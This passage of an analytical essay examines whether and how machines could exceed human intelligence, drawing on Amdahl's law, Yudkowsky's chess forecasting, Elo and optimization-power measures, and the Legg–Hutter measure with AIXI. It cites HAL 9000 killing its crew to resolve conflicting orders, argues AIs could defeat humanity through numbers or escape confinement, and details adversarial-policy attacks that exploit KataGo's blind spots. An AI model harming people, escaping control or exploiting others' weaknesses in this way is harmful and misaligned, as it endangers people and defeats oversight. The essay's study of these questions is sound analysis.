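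In the podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (Google DeepMind, 2025), Legg compared future AI with cranes and dragsters. People can't lift more than a crane or outrun a dragster, and he expects machines to beat them at thinking in the same way. Jennings objects that a crane, though much stronger than a person, is still only lifting. He also says that nobody calls a calculator superintelligent, although it beats everyone at arithmetic. This point is weaker because Bostrom's definition already excludes calculators for the same reason it excludes chess programs.

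### The eight modes

Deutsch had no list of all the kinds of explanation, but Jennings claims to have a complete list of the ways any mind can work. He defines intelligence as "the capacity to resolve incoherence under constraint". For example, a family that can't afford both the rent and a car repair can take money from its holiday fund or reconsider whether it needs a car. Jennings counts three types of constraint (on resources, information and structure) and four ways of dealing with them (reallocation, reinterpretation, restructuring and reorganisation). From these he gets exactly eight "modes". In his view, a mind that uses all eight as well as possible has reached the ceiling of intelligence, and extra computing power only lets it use them faster and on more problems.

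However, three types of constraint and four ways of dealing with them make twelve combinations. In his abstract, Jennings asserts that eight modes form a complete set, but he doesn't explain there why the other four combinations are excluded. He concedes that the framework could be wrong, but says he can't conceive of a ninth mode and that anyone who believes in one has to make the case for it. A mind without a ninth mode would have trouble describing it, as people would with the concepts that McGinn thought they could never form.

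Even a complete list of modes would not limit intelligence much. Turing's universal machine can run any program using only a few basic operations. A dog that finds one door closed and goes to another is also resolving a constraint. If dogs had all eight modes, a machine could be as far above people as people are above dogs without a ninth mode.

The ceiling also matters only if people are close to it, and Jennings gives no reason to think they are. A machine that used the eight modes much better than people do would surpass them at what he calls intelligence, and it might do so on ordinary hardware. AI researchers already make large gains of this sort. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, estimates that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation each year. Better algorithms have cut the computation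 needed to match a leading image-recognition system of 2012 by about two-thirds each year. At these rates, ten years would bring a gain of about 58 times from hardware and about 59,000 times from algorithms. The gain from algorithms is a gain in design, because the programs get the same result with far less computation. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* likewise treats larger brains, faster brains and better mind designs as separate gains.

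### Intelligence and techne

Jebari and Lundborg (2018) make a similar distinction in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, but use it to argue about how quickly machines will overtake people. They separate intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example by using technology. They hold that human intelligence has changed little over historical time while human techne has improved considerably. Archimedes could not have designed a jet engine, but this is probably not because he was less intelligent than the engineers who design them now.

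Jebari and Lundborg add that people differ more in techne than in intelligence. They infer that if machines overtake people in techne, they will probably do so over a long period rather than in an explosion, so human organisations could keep control. Presumably this is because the machines would pass the least capable people long before the most capable. But that wide range would take a long time to cross only if the machines improved slowly.

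The distinction between being more intelligent and being better equipped is fairly easy to apply to people, because their tools are mostly separate from their brains. It is harder to apply to software. When a language model uses a calculator program on the same computer, an engineer could reasonably call the calculator either the model's tool or part of the model. That choice determines whether the whole system counts as more intelligent or only better equipped.

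### Temple's one-seventh

Elliot Temple, a writer influenced by Popper and Deutsch, has estimated what greater speed would be worth. A reader quoted his calculation in a comment under Forrester's review, *Notes on “Superintelligence” by Nick Bostrom*. He reasoned that a hundred people have a hundred times the computing power of one person, so to a first approximation an AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person is worth a hundred people, and one a billion times as fast is worth a billion. Temple took the world's population as seven billion, so the faster AI would add about a seventh to civilisation's thinking. He concluded that this "wouldn't really change the world".

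The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that a given amount of thinking is worth the same however people divide it up. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl explained why this is false of computers. Some steps in a task need the results of earlier steps, so extra workers can't start on them. If a fraction *s* of the work has to happen in sequence and *n* workers share the rest equally, they finish sooner than one worker by a factor of

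$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/n}$$

If a fraction *s* of a task is sequential, adding workers can never speed it up by more than a factor of 1/*s*. For example, if a tenth of the task is sequential, a billion workers can be at most ten times as fast as one.

Suppose a problem would take one mathematician ten years, and one year of that work must be done in sequence. A billion equally good mathematicians would need a year and about a quarter of a second. One mathematician who thought a billion times faster would need about a third of a second. Temple's calculation treats the two as equal, although the faster mathematician finishes almost a year earlier.

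The sequential part of real research may be much larger than a tenth, because in the guessing and criticism that Deutsch describes, a good second guess depends on how the first one failed. One of Forrester's readers made a related objection, that an AI which could criticise its own ideas very quickly would also improve them faster. The reader who had quoted Temple replied that criticism only eliminates ideas, and that people already produce and criticise ideas in parallel on a huge scale. That is a fair point about an AI that only has the same thoughts as everyone else, but not about one that is already on its thousandth guess while everyone else is on their second.

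The comparison with seven billion people is also misleading, since most people don't do research. If about ten million people do research for a living, an AI with the thinking power of a billion people that did only research would multiply the world's research effort by about a hundred. Temple's calculation is also for a single machine, and by his own method, seven of them would double humanity's total thinking.

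Forrester doubts that greater speed would help much, because people thought for thousands of years at their present speed and made little progress. That history shows that speed isn't enough without good methods. But people have had good scientific methods for roughly four centuries, and a mind using them a thousand times as fast could do four centuries of thinking in about five months.

It could not do four centuries of experiments in that time, and Amdahl's reasoning applies to fast minds too. If half of a ten-year project is spent waiting for crops to grow, even an infinitely fast thinker needs five years. Speed should therefore help most in work that involves little waiting, such as mathematics and programming. Genewein and colleagues cite the conversion of Bun, a 500,000-line codebase, from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

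### Brains and data centres

On the Google DeepMind podcast, Legg compared the brain's hardware with that of a data centre and concluded that human intelligence is "absolutely not" the upper limit.

| | Brain | Data centre | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 200 million watts | 10 million |
| Weight | a few pounds | several million pounds | 1 million |
| Signal frequency | 100 to 200 hertz | 10 billion hertz | 50 to 100 million |
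| Signal speed | 30 metres per second | 300,000 kilometres per second | 10 million |

None of these ratios measures intelligence. A sperm whale's brain weighs about five times as much as a person's, but nobody thinks whales are five times as intelligent. The frequencies are especially misleading because a processor goes through a great many cycles to produce one word of a language model's answer. The blog post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* makes this objection. A reader's comment on the post estimates that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, could run one to two million times as fast as a brain if engineers built a separate circuit for each of its 175 billion connections. By the same estimate, the hardware would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one of the AI chips Nvidia introduced that year.

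Signal speed also limits how large a mind can be before communication between its parts becomes too slow. A human brain is roughly fifteen centimetres across, so at Legg's figure a signal takes about five milliseconds to cross it. In that time, light travels 1,500 kilometres and a signal in optical fibre travels about 1,000. A machine as wide as France could therefore have about the same internal delay as one brain. If people are more intelligent than chimpanzees partly because they have more cortex, machines have far more room for this kind of growth.

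### What people with tools could share

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds that increase with computing power. People with good tools can partly share three of them: the speed of taking in and producing information, memory, and processing speed. A historian with a search engine can find a phrase in a million books within a second, though she still hasn't read them. A database holds more than any brain, but she has to think to look something up, and she is unlikely to connect two facts if she has never had both in mind. She can also hand calculations to a computer, but she still does her own part of the work at the usual speed, and by Amdahl's formula that soon limits how much faster she can finish the whole task.

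The other three depend on the mind being software. A program can move to a better computer, perhaps even while it is running. Its owner can copy it along with everything it has learned, or stop it and restart it later. Copies can learn directly from one another's experience, for instance by averaging the changes each would make to its connections. A company that had trained one digital surgeon could run a thousand copies the same afternoon, whereas a medical school has to train each surgeon from the start.

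Forrester argues that if a superintelligence could use some powerful technology, capitalism would make that technology cheap enough for everyone, and the machine would lose its advantage. That may well happen with search engines and databases, but people can't copy themselves as a machine could unless they first turn themselves into software.

The comparison would also be meaningless if people could use unlimited tools. Genewein and colleagues point out that people could then match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. They therefore compare a superintelligence with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The machine has to outperform such groups reliably, in a tenth of the time or less. It could do this through speed and copies alone, so Jennings's super-equipped machine could count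 as superintelligent by their standard.

Forrester finds collective superintelligence uninteresting because the people who cooperate do all the thinking, which leaves no extra level of intelligence. The same reasoning would imply that a brain has no intelligence beyond that of its neurons. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that intelligence is social to begin with, and cites findings that advanced AI models reason more accurately by simulating several agents internally. If so, part of what looks like one mind's intelligence consists of good organisation.

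Equipment may also change how a mind thinks. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence, as summarised by Genewein and colleagues, argues that people form deep models and abstractions because they can communicate only slowly and have to compress what they know. Machines that exchange data at high speed might never form such models and abstractions, or might form very different ones. If Lawrence is right, Jennings can't separate thinking from equipment as cleanly as he wants, although the better-equipped mind might be the worse thinker.

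### Whether the dispute is only about a word

Jennings doesn't think that super-equipped machines would be safe. He warns of "familiar dysfunction operating at civilisational scale and electronic speed", citing HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to make the mission succeed and to hide the mission's purpose from the crew, and it resolves the conflict by killing them. It can do this without superhuman insight because it controls the life support. A person with a similar fault would usually have less authority, and colleagues would have hours or days to step in, whereas an AI in charge of a power grid could do its damage in milliseconds.

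He finds this more hopeful than the idea of an incomprehensible mind, since engineers can study familiar faults and monitor machines for them. But an engineer's ability to understand a fault is little help if the power grid fails before they have done so. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay from the side of the debate that Jennings criticises, also argues that AIs no more intelligent than people could defeat humanity if they rivalled it in numbers and resources. It compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

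Jennings and Legg could agree about a machine's speed, its number of copies and every task at which it beat people, and they might still disagree about whether it could have a good idea that it could never explain to anyone. Jennings thinks such an idea would not be intelligent at all and might just be noise. But a safe-cracker can open a safe without being able to explain her method. Any other disagreement between them would mostly be about what to call the machine, and Legg admits that every definition of superintelligence he has tried has had significant problems.

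"Super-equipped" is often the more informative word, because it suggests how the machine wins. People should do relatively well on problems that involve a lot of waiting if the machine wins by thinking quickly, and on problems that nobody can divide up if it wins because there are a million copies of it. "It was superintelligent" implies neither of these things. But "super-equipped" leaves out better design, and it wrongly suggests that people could always catch up by buying the same equipment. Using it also requires knowing where the machine's advantage comes from. Long before anyone knows that, a government may need to judge whether its experts could stop the machine, and a word that covers every source of advantage is more useful for that.

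## Predicting that a chess champion will win without predicting the moves

A government that wants to know whether its experts could stop a machine may have to make a forecast without knowing what the machine will do. Yudkowsky examined a small version of this problem in his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*. He believed that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, was a highly intelligent chess player, but had no idea what moves Kasparov would make. He asked whether his belief was therefore "a cleverly masked form of total ignorance".

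To make the problem harder, Yudkowsky imagined Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. To guess either player's next move, he would look for the best move he could find, so in any given position he would make the same guess for both. He still believed Kasparov was better, and he needed to say what he expected to see as a result.

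He answered that he expected the game to end in one of the vast number of positions that count as a win for Kasparov. The better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on those positions. If the game ended in any of the vast number of other positions, that would count against his belief. So the belief passes Popper's test, even though it doesn't predict any moves.

Yudkowsky's second example is a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. At each junction he can't predict whether they will turn left, turn right or go straight on, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city and had to take a completely different route. He needs to know only that his friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get there. Unlike astronomers predicting an eclipse,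 who need to know where the Moon is now, he doesn't need to know where the drive begins.

He calls anything that can be predicted in this way an "optimization process", a term that covers natural selection as well as minds.

### A random Kasparov

In *Expected Creative Surprises*, an essay from the same series, Yudkowsky showed that a person's belief about who will win can contain information that their beliefs about the moves lack. He imagined writing down, for every chess position, how likely he thought Kasparov was to make each legal move. A computer then plays by choosing moves at random with those probabilities. In any position, Yudkowsky would make the same predictions about the computer's next move as about Kasparov's. But he expects to beat the computer easily and to lose badly to Kasparov.

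Suppose Yudkowsky thinks there is a 5 per cent chance on each turn that Kasparov will make a move that looks terrible to Yudkowsky. A computer that picks its moves at random using Yudkowsky's probabilities has an 87 per cent chance of making at least one such move in forty turns, and most of those moves will be as terrible as they look. When Kasparov makes one, such as giving up his queen, he does it because he has seen something that Yudkowsky missed. An unexpected move therefore makes Yudkowsky more hopeful against the computer and less hopeful against Kasparov.

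A perfect reasoner, who could work out every consequence of every move, would derive the result of the game from the probabilities of the moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to found, makes this point with a randomised version of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in a 1997 match. People can't calculate that far, so for them, knowing that a player is stronger is separate from knowing how likely each move is.

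### Ratings and bits

Chess players put numbers on such beliefs with a rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised around 1960. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, that player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A lead of 400 rating points raises the expected score to about 0.91, and a lead of 800 raises it to about 0.99. Kasparov's highest rating was 2,851, and a grandmaster must have reached 2,500 at some point. If Mr. G is rated exactly 2,500, Kasparov should score about 88 points in a hundred games. If Kasparov scored only 50, the forecast would be wrong by far more than luck could explain.

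Ratings also predict how players who have never met would score against each other. If Anna's rating is 400 points above Ben's, she should score ten points for every one he scores. If Ben's rating is 400 points above Carl's, Anna's is 800 above Carl's, and she should score a hundred points for every one he scores. Researchers use ratings in this way to support claims about machines. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls its agent for an online strategy game superhuman partly because the agent ranked first under every rating method tried, over 173,776 games among 14,616 players.

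Elo's system needs opponents and a record of games. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky proposed a measure that needs neither. It requires a list of possible outcomes and a ranking of them from best to worst by the agent's own preferences. The agent's optimization power, in bits, is

$$-\log_2 \left( \frac{\text{outcomes at least as good as the one reached}}{\text{all possible outcomes}} \right)$$

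Suppose a safe has ten switches, and only one of the 1,024 possible settings opens it. Opening it means reaching one outcome in 1,024, which counts as 10 bits. If two settings opened it, opening it would count as 9 bits, since each extra bit halves the target. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of reaching the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the result counts as 2 bits.

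A burglar could also get the 10 bits by trying every setting in turn, which takes very little intelligence. Several readers complained that the measure ignores how many attempts the agent makes. Another asked how it distinguishes intelligence from wealth, since a rich person can reach unlikely outcomes by hiring people. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as bits in a single domain, so his definition at least excludes the burglar.

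The choice of outcomes is a more serious problem. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that when only one try in a million would match an outcome, it is unclear what "a million random tries" means. In chess, someone could choose a final position at random or play random legal moves until the game ended, and the two methods would produce wins at different rates. If the outcomes are all the possible final positions, Kasparov also gets the same number of bits for beating a beginner as for beating Mr. G, because the same positions count as wins. Yudkowsky admits that nobody can calculate exact values for most real problems and regards the measure as an ideal to aim at. The Elo formula is far more useful for forecasting who will win, but only when there are past games to go on.

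### Pinballs, thermostats and secret wishes

An early reader was unimpressed by the airport example. Nobody can calculate a pinball's path through the bumpers, but everybody knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and the reader asked whether that made gravity highly intelligent.

The usual reply is to imagine an obstacle. If someone blocks the hole, the ball stops against the obstacle, but a driver who meets a closed road finds another one, even if it means heading away from the airport for a while. William James made the same comparison in 1890. Iron filings pulled towards a magnet will press against a card that separates them from it, whereas Romeo will climb over a wall that separates him from Juliet.

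Another reply uses the random Kasparov, a computer that picks moves at random according to Yudkowsky's probabilities for Kasparov's moves. It doesn't play like a champion, so predicting that Kasparov will win requires a further belief about what he is trying to do. An engineer who measured how often the ball bounces left or right at each bumper needs no such belief about the ball, because a random simulation with those frequencies would also end in the hole. This difference depends on the observer, though. Someone who knew Kasparov's brain well enough to give nearly exact probabilities could build a random player almost as good as he is. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict a person as people predict a machine, without mentioning goals.

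A thermostat is a harder counterexample to dismiss than a pinball because it corrects for disturbances, as the driver does. A homeowner who sets one to 20 degrees can predict the temperature of the room next Tuesday, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many guests arrive. So reaching a predictable end by unpredictable steps isn't by itself a sign of intelligence. The thermostat may differ from the driver only in range, since it controls one quantity by one means and has no other way to heat the room if the boiler breaks.

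The airport forecast also depends on knowing what the friend wants. If he drove to the harbour instead, someone determined to call him a brilliant planner could say he had secretly wanted to go there. If his goal can be chosen after the fact, every outcome counts as a success, and "he succeeded because he was intelligent" is no better than the explanation in Molière that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

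Yudkowsky's safeguard is that an assumed goal has to improve prediction. Recording a random-looking sequence of thirty coin flips takes 30 bits. Someone who thinks a hidden mind wanted exactly that sequence also needs 30 bits to describe what the mind wanted, plus more to describe the mind itself, so the theory makes the record longer. If the next thirty flips came out in the same order, the theory would start to be useful, though a simpler one such as "the coin repeats itself" might work as well. Yudkowsky thinks it is worth talking about goals when people can disturb a process enough to make its steps unpredictable, but not enough to change where it ends up.

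We know Kasparov's goal from the rules of chess, but we have no such source for a future machine's goals, which are the subject of a separate dispute. Predicting that the machine will get what it wants tells us very little unless we know what that is. Arbital suggests that people could still recognise good engineering without knowing its purpose. If explorers found superconducting cables in an alien machine, they could guess that its builders wanted to move power efficiently, even without knowing what the power was for. The cables would be evidence of great ability, but the explorers still couldn't predict what the aliens would eventually bring about.

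### Away from the chessboard

Chess also has fixed rules, which help a forecaster a lot. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a beginner can't imagine every move a top chess program might make but knows it won't knock over the board. Outside chess, nobody has a complete list of the possible moves. A much more capable opponent might therefore win by a method that the loser had never thought of as a move. This makes the opponent's actions harder to predict but doesn't obviously make it less likely to win.

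It matters more that luck plays almost no part in chess and that the players start with equal pieces. No degree of intelligence gives anyone an edge at a fair roulette wheel, and a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw with another player who knows the game. If Kasparov began without his queen and both rooks, a decent club player would probably beat him. Anyone who forecasts that a superintelligence would defeat a state therefore has to argue that the contest is more like chess than roulette and that the machine wouldn't start at too great a disadvantage, because neither follows from the claim that it "greatly exceeds human performance".

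The drive to the airport shows that this kind of forecast can work outside chess. But both forecasts rely on a track record, since people have ridden in many cars and Kasparov had played hundreds of recorded games. A superintelligence would have no such record when the forecast was most needed, unless its makers had first tested it in smaller contests.

Deutsch ranks explanation above prediction, as does Forrester in *Notes on "Superintelligence" by Nick Bostrom*. Even a correct forecast falls short of that standard, because "Kasparov is stronger" doesn't explain what Mr. G did wrong.

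Saying that Kasparov won because he is stronger still explains a little. In 1930 the biologist Ronald Fisher explained why most species have about as many males as females. If males become scarce, the average male has more offspring than the average female, so parents who tend to have sons get more grandchildren, and males become more common again. The philosopher Elliott Sober called this an equilibrium explanation, because it shows, without tracing the actual births, why many different starting points would have led to the same result. "Kasparov is stronger" is somewhat similar, since it implies that he would also have won if Mr. G had chosen a different defence. But Fisher also identified what pushes the ratio back, and the remark about Kasparov includes no such mechanism. A coach's observation that Mr. G plays badly when he is short of time would be closer to Fisher's explanation.

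### Prophecy and the opaque wall

Another of Forrester's objections would rule out all forecasts about superintelligence. He calls Bostrom's attempts to predict how such a machine would behave "just prophecy, which is impossible". He argues that the future depends on what people do, which will depend on what they know by then. Nobody can have that knowledge now, because then it would be present knowledge.

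He takes the argument from Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* and from Deutsch. In a talk to an Oxford student society, summarised in the LessWrong post *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, Deutsch said that science can't predict anything whose course the growth of knowledge will affect. Deutsch thinks that even giving probabilities is a mistake in such cases. In a passage of *The Beginning of Infinity* discussed in Zender's reading notes, he writes that people in 1900 hadn't thought of the internet or nuclear power at all, so they didn't consider them unlikely.

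Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected superhuman machines but came to a similar conclusion. He had once tried to write a story about the first person with amplified intelligence. The magazine editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge wrote that "our old models must be discarded" once greater-than-human intelligence arrives, and that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future".

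The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy later argued, in the form of a proof, that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than people (Yampolskiy, 2019). The version in Mind Matters (2019) is a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself and would be as smart as it is, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. According to the article, statistical predictions could still do better than chance.

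Popper's argument and Vinge's have the same structure. Anyone who could predict the content of a future discovery would already have made it, and anyone who could predict all of Kasparov's moves could play as well as he does. Yudkowsky accepts this, but answers that people can predict the consequences of a thought without being able to think it. The engineers who built Deep Blue couldn't foresee its moves, and a program whose moves they could foresee would have played no better than they did. But they knew Deep Blue would try to win and had good reason to think it would often succeed.

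A Popperian can reply that Deep Blue only calculated and created no knowledge, so the argument about prophecy doesn't apply to it. This reply doesn't cover Kasparov, who presumably created knowledge when he found a new idea in an opening. In an online discussion of Deutsch's talk, one of his defenders conceded that small amounts of new knowledge in narrow areas are predictable, as when a novelist who hasn't yet worked out the whole plot expects to finish the book.

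Deutsch makes forecasts of this type himself. In the Oxford talk, he expected the good guys to make faster progress than the bad guys, though he couldn't know what either would discover. He also makes a claim about future knowledge when he says that artificial scientists will never use concepts people can't understand. He would say that this claim follows from an explanation. That defence is legitimate, but it is also open to anyone who has a decent explanation of why one side is more capable than the other.

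The charge of prophecy is much stronger against forecasts of dates and inventions. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this on trends in computer hardware, but he could not know which ideas the programmers would need. He also did not hold strictly to his claim that an opaque wall hides the future, since he argued in the same essay that people could not keep such a machine confined.

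It also has some force against forecasts about contests, because the side everyone expects to lose can make discoveries too, and the forecaster can't know what they will be.

### How amateurs beat the Go programs

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. By 2022 the strongest program anyone could download was KataGo, which had learned by playing against itself. An earlier program, ELF OpenGo, had won all twenty of its games against four leading professionals, and KataGo had then beaten ELF OpenGo. Someone who reasoned about KataGo as Yudkowsky did about Kasparov would have predicted that it would beat every amateur in the world, without being able to foresee its moves.

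*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained one Go program solely to beat another, KataGo. The new program played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy to compute KataGo's replies when looking ahead. The first version learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all, and a simple rule against early passing stopped it completely.

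The researchers then trained another attacker against the protected version. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won 97.3 per cent of a thousand games against KataGo at a setting where KataGo plays far better than the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the attacker still won 36 games out of 50. In a typical loss, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

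The attacker lost to human amateurs but beat KataGo, a program that beats professionals. Ratings can't represent a circle like that. Under Elo's formula, an amateur rated 1,600 points below KataGo would score about one point in ten thousand games, and an even weaker player should do worse. Other researchers had argued in 2020 that such circles become rarer in games like Go as the players get stronger.

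One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, including one in which he gave it a nine-stone head start. A professional with that head start would essentially never lose to anyone.

KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training, and by May 2023 the original attacker had stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two others. They retrained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and it won 56 per cent of games against the network of May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. They also found a new attack in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't legally capture one in return.

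As a second defence, they ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, beat the resulting defender in 81 per cent of games at a moderate setting. Finally, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, and ring attacks beat that as well. The defences did make attacks require more computing power, and longer searches helped. In *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' organisation FAR.AI reports that one attacker's success against the December 2023 network fell from 65 to 27 per cent when KataGo searched sixteen times as many positions.

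More recent work on other games points the same way. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compared card-game agents that were closely matched against each other, and found a 28-point difference between them against an opponent trained to exploit them. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) used Connect Four and Chomp, which are small enough for a computer to check every move against perfect play, and found that programs with excellent results still kept missing necessary moves. The Generals.io agent's ratings come from ordinary play on a public ladder, so they are weak evidence of how it would do against a program built to find its mistakes.

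An explanation would have been more useful here than a rating. KataGo had learned almost entirely by playing against itself, and Tseng and colleagues think this is the most likely reason for its blind spot, since an opponent with the same misconception about rings would never have exploited it. Someone who knew how KataGo had learned could have suspected a weakness before anyone found one, but its record against professionals showed no sign of it.

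Yudkowsky's defenders can say that KataGo is a narrow program that doesn't learn during a match, and that a general intelligence would have noticed that it kept losing its rings. That seems likely, but it is a further claim about how such a mind works, and it doesn't follow from the fact that the mind usually wins. The attackers also had an advantage that people might not have against a superintelligence, because KataGo didn't change while they practised on it for the equivalent of more than two thousand days on a single graphics processor. However, attackers didn't always need to practise on the program they wanted to beat. People who had learned the ring attack from games against KataGo used it to beat several other superhuman Go programs.

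## The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence and its hidden choice

A chess rating covers one game, and Yudkowsky's bits depend on somebody's list of possible outcomes. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a single number that would measure any machine, animal or person across every task. They condensed dozens of definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of this definition mathematically.

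### From a sentence to a formula

An agent is anything that receives signals and chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if she is right. If the coins are fair, she should always guess one head, which wins half the time. If they are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes her guess. The formula has no separate symbol for goals, because the goal in any environment is whatever earns the reward there.

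Measuring performance across a "wide range" of environments requires some kind of average. There are infinitely many possible environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. For example, if an intelligence test gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the correct next number is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers followed by 58, but an examiner would mark 58 wrong because adding two each time is a simpler rule.

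They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero over and over. A record of a trillion coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. The full measure is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(\pi, \mu)$$

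Here π is the agent, and μ is an environment in E, the set of all environments a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which can't exceed 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. The sum Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

The weights keep unintelligent agents from scoring well by luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Anyone who says yes gets the note, but the man secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. Saying yes is still the intelligent choice, and the formula scores it higher because the same game without the gun is simpler and so gets more weight.

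Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A program that only tallies which actions have earned rewards scores higher, although it would always lose to Deep Blue at chess. A program that plans ahead scores higher still. In one test environment, a playground slide, the agent gets a small reward immediately for resting at the bottom. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down afterward earns sixteen times as much as resting.

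### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had described in 2000. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs, as in Solomonoff induction. It calculates the reward every possible plan would bring in each environment, then takes the first step of the plan with the highest expected reward. After seeing the result, it repeats the process.

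No computer can run AIXI. To find the shortest program that produces a given output, a computer would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those run forever without giving an answer. Turing proved that no program can identify all the programs that run forever. Researchers can write approximations to AIXI that improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues report that the brute-force versions need very rapidly increasing amounts of it to improve steadily.

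AIXI has the best weighted average, but it isn't necessarily the best in every environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. It starts with no knowledge of roads, while Google's driving system starts with a lot. Genewein and colleagues note that, for a fair comparison, AIXI should first see all the data the engineers used to train the other system.

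### Superintelligence as part of a scale

Genewein and thirteen colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, use the measure in their report to say where superintelligence lies. They place AGI, which they take to mean roughly the level of a median human, at one point on the scale and AIXI at the far end, with superintelligence covering a stretch in between. They don't name a score at which it begins, and they say they aren't using the formula literally. Their practical standard is that a superintelligence must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts at virtually everything people do.

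They also considered a stricter standard, under which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it would barely change its results. They rejected it partly because it invites the conclusion that people would be obsolete, even though somebody would still have to decide which of the machine's results were worth having.

A continuous scale has no point at which a mind becomes better in kind, so it doesn't mark where Bostrom's quality superintelligence would begin. Every machine below AIXI is also an ordinary program. This removes some of what Deutsch considers supernatural, though a person who could carry out the program's steps might still not understand the program.

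Genewein and colleagues also stress that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. It couldn't send signals faster than light, and it would need energy to compute. It would still have to wait for many experiments to finish and work from imprecise measurements, and it would need time and materials to build things. It also couldn't have a general method for telling whether any given program will run forever, because Turing proved that no such method exists.

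These limits make the concept more respectable but don't help much with forecasting. Genewein and colleagues admit that they don't settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the climate of 1800. Some limits are also less firm than they look. As Genewein and colleagues note, the known limits on how quickly a computer can solve a problem often apply only to the hardest cases. Approximate solutions often work well in practice with far less computation.

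### The reference machine

The length of a program depends on the programming language. The rules of chess take many lines in most languages, but a language with chess built in could express them in one word. Legg and Hutter therefore had to choose one universal computer, called the reference machine, and measure the length of every program in that machine's language.

For many purposes the choice of machine hardly matters. Any universal machine can imitate any other given an interpreter, a program that translates between them, so switching machines changes a complexity by at most the length of the interpreter. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the field's usual practice as proving only theorems that hold for every choice of machine. This works well for predicting a sequence, because changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. But a fixed difference in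 length can change an environment's weight enormously, and a 100-bit interpreter could change it by a factor of about 10³⁰.

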